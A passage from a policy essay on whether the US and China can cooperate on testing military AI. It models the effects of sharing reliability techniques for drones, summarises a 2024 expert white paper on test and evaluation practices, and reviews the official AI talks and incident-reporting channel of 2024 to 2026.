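Now suppose that the PLA refuses to field the drones until the rate falls to one in 200. Its own engineers would reach that rate after six years, leaving 400 drone-years of service and two expected failures. With American help they would reach it after four years, leaving 600 drone-years and three expected failures. The help would add one expected failure and give China 200 more drone-years of service.

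In a middle case, the PLA would wait four years to field the drones without help, but the technique gives it enough confidence to field them after two. Expected failures fall from six to four, while China gains 200 drone-years.

| What decides the fielding date | Expected failures without help | Expected failures with help | Extra drone-years for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed schedule | 6 | 3 | 0 |
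| A required failure rate | 2 | 3 | 200 |
| Leaders' confidence | 6 | 4 | 200 |

The result depends mainly on how the PLA is assumed to decide when to field a weapon. If it fields weapons on a fixed schedule, sharing is worthwhile. If it insists on a required failure rate, sharing is a mistake, however little the United States fears the extra drones. The United States needs to weigh extra drones against dangerous failures only in the middle case, where sharing is worthwhile if Washington would accept 100 more drone-years of Chinese service to prevent one dangerous failure.

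This means the rival that cares most about safety is the easiest to talk to, but help with reliability may also speed up its weapons the most. The Chinese evidence doesn't settle which case applies. The Chinese experts Bresnick studied favour developing AI weapons despite their doubts, and the PLA sets short deadlines for its prototypes, both of which fit the case of a fixed schedule. The experts' warning that distrust will keep soldiers from using AI fits the other two cases better.

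Even on a fixed schedule, sharing would be less attractive if the technique also made each drone 10 per cent more effective, because China would gain the equivalent of 60 drone-years. It would also be less attractive if Chinese engineers would have found the technique themselves after the drones had been in service for two years. There would then be four failures without sharing, and sharing would prevent only one of them.

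Sharing a test procedure could have quite different effects from sharing a technique. Suppose the PLA is following its fixed schedule when a procedure it learned from the Americans exposes the fault, and the PLA delays the drones for two years to repair them. Expected failures fall from six to two, and China has 200 fewer drone-years of service. The United States would benefit from both changes, provided that Chinese commanders accepted the delay. If the drones passed the test instead, the procedure might give the commanders the confidence to field them early.

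## What has been tried: an expert text on testing and the official talks

Unofficial experts have gone much further on testing military AI than the American and Chinese governments have. In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts finished a white paper with 22 practices for testing weapons and related military systems that rely heavily on AI. They had worked on it for nearly two years in a Track 2 dialogue, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Earlier meetings included academics and former officials from the United States, China, Russia and elsewhere, whose backgrounds ranged from intelligence to computer science. The aim was to see whether such a mixed group could agree on how to make these systems safer.

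CNAS mentions no role for CSET, but the dialogue resembles what Imbrie and Kania had proposed five years earlier, since specialists worked on one technical problem until they had a common text.

### The 22 practices

The full text, *AI MILITARY MODEL PRACTICES FOR TEVV*, has ten practices on design and development, five on deployment, and seven on standards, incidents and confidence-building.

In the design group, the experts want militaries to plan for testing from the start and keep testing until they retire the system. Test data should come from conditions as close as possible to real use. Militaries can seldom record an enemy's equipment at will, so testers may add synthetic data, but they should keep track of where all the data came from. They should also decide in advance how much to rely on simulation and how to check the simulation. Other practices in this group cover unusual cases,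 failsafes, legal review, and whether operators can really supervise the system under operational conditions.

One of the experts' design practices covers generative AI, including the large language models behind chatbots. They say a military that builds such a model into a weapon or a decision-support system should specify "negligible limits" for its errors and test against them. This put the experts ahead of the Pentagon's test manual from the same month, which left out generative AI. But calling for a negligible error rate is much easier than working out how to measure one.

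The deployment practices apply to complete systems in the field. Testers should check how the parts work together, including older equipment the AI must connect to. They should look for errors with catastrophic results, especially in strategic command and control, and use "red teams", people who attack the system and question its design. The military should review hazards before it uses a system somewhere new, watch its performance afterwards and manage the data it collects.

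The seven remaining practices are mostly for governments. The experts ask them to draw on civilian standards, consider what role the United Nations should have, share lessons and set up training that brings together engineers, officers and lawyers. They also want governments to work out how to investigate serious incidents, publish parts of their approach to testing and consider which practices could become binding. Until states have more experience with these systems, they should follow the precautionary principle, which means pausing to review a technology whose effects are unknown or disputed. This may be the hardest advice to follow, given the PLA's short deadlines for prototypes and American talk of going faster.

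### A drone in new waters

A navy might train the sonar software of an autonomous mine-hunting underwater drone in cold, quiet northern waters, then want to use the drone in a warm, crowded strait near another country's border. Temperature and saltiness affect how sound travels through water, so an object the software learned to recognize in the north may return a different echo in the strait.

Under the 22 practices, the navy should retest the drone before moving it. The retest may be narrower than the original tests. For example, the navy might run the software on sonar recordings from the strait and repeat the navigation trials, but skip the hull tests. It should also check whether the crew can still supervise the drone. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so an operator who could stop the drone at any moment during a surface trial may be unable to reach it once it dives.

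The next step is the hazard review, in which the navy identifies what could go wrong in the strait and fixes what it can. Fishing nets and ferries are obvious hazards. A less obvious one is a small navigation error, which is harmless in the open sea but in the strait could carry the drone across the border. The engineers could make the drone surface and stop whenever its position estimate becomes too uncertain. The navy should also decide who may update the software in the field, so that a crew in a hurry doesn't install an untested fix.

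Once the drone is in use, the navy compares its record with the goals set for it, such as how many mines it misses and how many rocks it reports as mines, and has to correct any shortfall. The experts urge special care with systems that keep learning in use. If the drone adjusts its own software on patrol, it gradually ends up running a version that nobody has tested, and an enemy could corrupt that software by feeding the drone misleading echoes.

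Suppose the drone crosses the border anyway and hits a foreign patrol boat. The experts suggest that governments consider standards for investigating such incidents in advance. These could settle which incidents call for an investigation, whether it may extend beyond the country responsible, how to handle secret information, and how much to tell the public or other governments. They could help prevent accidental escalation, because the neighbour has to judge quickly whether someone sent the drone on purpose. For instance, if the two countries had already agreed to hand over navigation logs within two days, the neighbour's leaders would have some evidence, though they would still have to consider whether the log was genuine.

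### What the experts left open

The text contains no numerical thresholds. One navy could retest the drone with 30 dives and another with 300, and both could say they had followed the practices. If neither saw a failure, the first could be 95 per cent confident only that its drone fails on fewer than about one in ten dives, while the second could be equally confident that its drone fails on fewer than about one in a hundred. The experts also did not define a "different operational environment", so a navy that decided the strait was much like its home waters could skip the retest.

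They also included no way to verify that a military tests as it claims to, and no duty on any government. Many of the practices for governments are only to "consider" something, including the question of binding rules and enforcement.

This vagueness probably made agreement easier, as Bucknall and colleagues' preference for protocols over evaluations would suggest. A text with numbers in it would have been much harder to agree on. The vagueness also limited the risk of helping a rival improve its weapons, since the experts described good testing without revealing data or techniques. The white paper is good evidence that Chinese and American specialists can agree on what careful testing looks like, but not that either military tests this way.

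### What a government can publish without a deal

The experts list several things that a state could publish without harming its security, including its policy for designing AI-enabled systems, its criteria for deciding how rigorously to test them, and its scale for judging how serious an accident is. States would not need to negotiate before publishing any of these.

In February 2025 the US Department of Defense cleared its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems for unlimited public release. The guidebook recommends bringing in testers while engineers are still developing the model, and making sure that requirements can be tested. Testers should also help decide how troops will use the system, because a model that is safe for one purpose may be unsafe for another.

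The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a particular property. Engineers might prove, for example, that the underwater drone's control program never commands a dive below a set depth. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a sample of test dives because it covers every case within its assumptions. Formal methods are less useful for the sonar because nobody can write a complete mathematical description of what a mine sounds like.

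A Chinese officer can learn from a guidebook like this what American testers are supposed to ask, but not whether they asked it about a particular weapon or what they found. American testers would learn about as much from similar Chinese guidance. The Pentagon also expects to update the guidebook as methods improve.

Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China's 2021 position paper on regulating military AI warned of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. A shared worry about escalation gives the two governments a reason to talk, but it leaves open how either of them checks a weapon before using it.

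### Official talks from 2024 to 2026

After the tense first talks in Geneva in May 2024, more than two years passed before the next official dialogue on AI. The governments reached one narrow agreement in between, in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Even that statement took a year of hard diplomacy, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler.

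The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information leaders would base that decision on. A government could keep its promise and still give its leaders a false warning from a badly tested model. Stokes and Remler wanted experts from the two countries to work out what human control should mean in practice. Those discussions would be a natural place to talk about how each side tests its warning systems.

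China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation when Xi met President Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but nothing followed directly. Accounts differ slightly on what came of their next meeting, in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed to launch new talks. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it.

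The official talks began in New York in September 2026, between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Imbrie and Kania had wanted AI discussed in security dialogues and between the armed forces. Economic officials meet often and have many concessions to exchange, which may help keep AI on the agenda. But they don't test weapons, and a dispute over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the AI talks too.

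Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The difference may be harmless, but the governments did not use a common name for the subject, and Imbrie and Kania's programme starts with common definitions.

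### Testing and the November agenda

The American agenda included testing, but only developers' testing of new models. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be somewhat useful to military testers, since armed forces may build similar models into their own systems. It would not cover how a missile's software handles decoys, or when a navy should retest a drone.

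Yuyuan Tantian's Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, based partly on conversations with people close to the negotiations, listed three likely subjects for the November talks: how to classify AI risks, what rules to set for reporting incidents, and how to place AI governance within wider exchanges that gave China and other countries a full part. Military testing was not on the list, but the proposed reporting rules overlap with the 2024 white paper because they would settle which incidents a government must report, how soon and in what detail.

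In mid-November, neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear whether a military accident would count as an incident. A drone hitting a patrol boat would be an AI incident in any ordinary sense, but the officials who designed the channel had mostly talked about advanced models.

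Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military operations.

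If Bessent's account is right, the commitment reaches well beyond nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. A single interceptor fired at a false target might not count as a "major" operation, although it could start a crisis. And a strike would still have human involvement if a person approved it on the advice of a faulty model.

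It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place as a separate session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, still described it as set for that month. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have treated that leaders' meeting as the exchange. None of these accounts describes any discussion of how the two militaries test their AI.

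### The survey of former officials and safety experts

Before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked two groups of experts what the governments could usefully discuss, and reported the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk. One group consisted of seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other consisted of six people who worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial "Track 2" talks. Both groups rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make real progress, and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

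Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful than the safety group, with lower expectations for nearly every topic. The former officials put only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software.

The leading topics on feasibility and value combined were AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and renewed talks on nuclear risk. Testing of military AI was not among them. This is weak evidence against the topic, since Kimmel drew the list from a paper on AI safety and governance and from news coverage of the planned dialogue, neither of which focuses on weapons. The sample was also small, at thirteen people drawn from Kimmel's contacts and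 their referrals. Still, the gap between the groups is a reason for caution in judging the chances of official agreement by the mood of Track 2 meetings.

### Modest measures and their critics

Lonergan compares the new dialogue and incident channel with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. By that standard, an incident channel is worth having if it carries one useful message in a crisis. Lonergan argues that people should not judge the two measures as arms control. They don't restrain either country's AI or alter the balance of power, and they have no enforcement or verification.

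Stokes and Remler argue for military talks in particular. They say that if an AI system launched a cyberattack on the wrong target, or one country's autonomous drone ship collided with another's, having discussed such cases beforehand would help each side tell an accident from an intended act. They consider military AI the easiest part of the AI agenda to make progress on, because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. Kimmel's former officials partly support this view, since nuclear risk was one of the two topics they thought feasible. But when the two governments started talking, they began with advanced models in general.

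Contact between the two governments may fail when it is most needed, as it has in past crises. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call on the emergency telephone link, but the PLA did not connect the call, according to Kimmel. China also suspended several military dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

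Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two countries only to accept that they share certain dangers, not to trust each other first. That is true of setting one up, but using it takes a little trust, because the government that receives an alert has to believe at least part of it. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the system was easily achievable but questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively.

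Enforcement is a separate problem. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that deal short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". The same difficulty arises if one side alerts the other to a stray drone and says only that it meant no harm. The alert is more useful if it includes facts the other side can check, such as where the drone was, when its operators lost contact and whether they have ordered the rest of the fleet to stop.

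American sceptics also worry that any agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China. Stokes and Remler reply that Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can press for conduct the United States has already accepted. This argument is persuasive for test procedures, since the Pentagon would be asking China to do what its own manuals recommend, but less so for promises about operations that neither side can observe.

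Even failed talks can be informative. The former officials whom Chow interviewed argued that a dialogue gives Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses in AI. Chinese officials can presumably also learn about American weaknesses, so both sides have reason to attend but also to say little. Incident rules may therefore suit them better than discussion of particular systems, and the 2024 white paper already lists what those rules should settle, in wording that Chinese and American experts have accepted.
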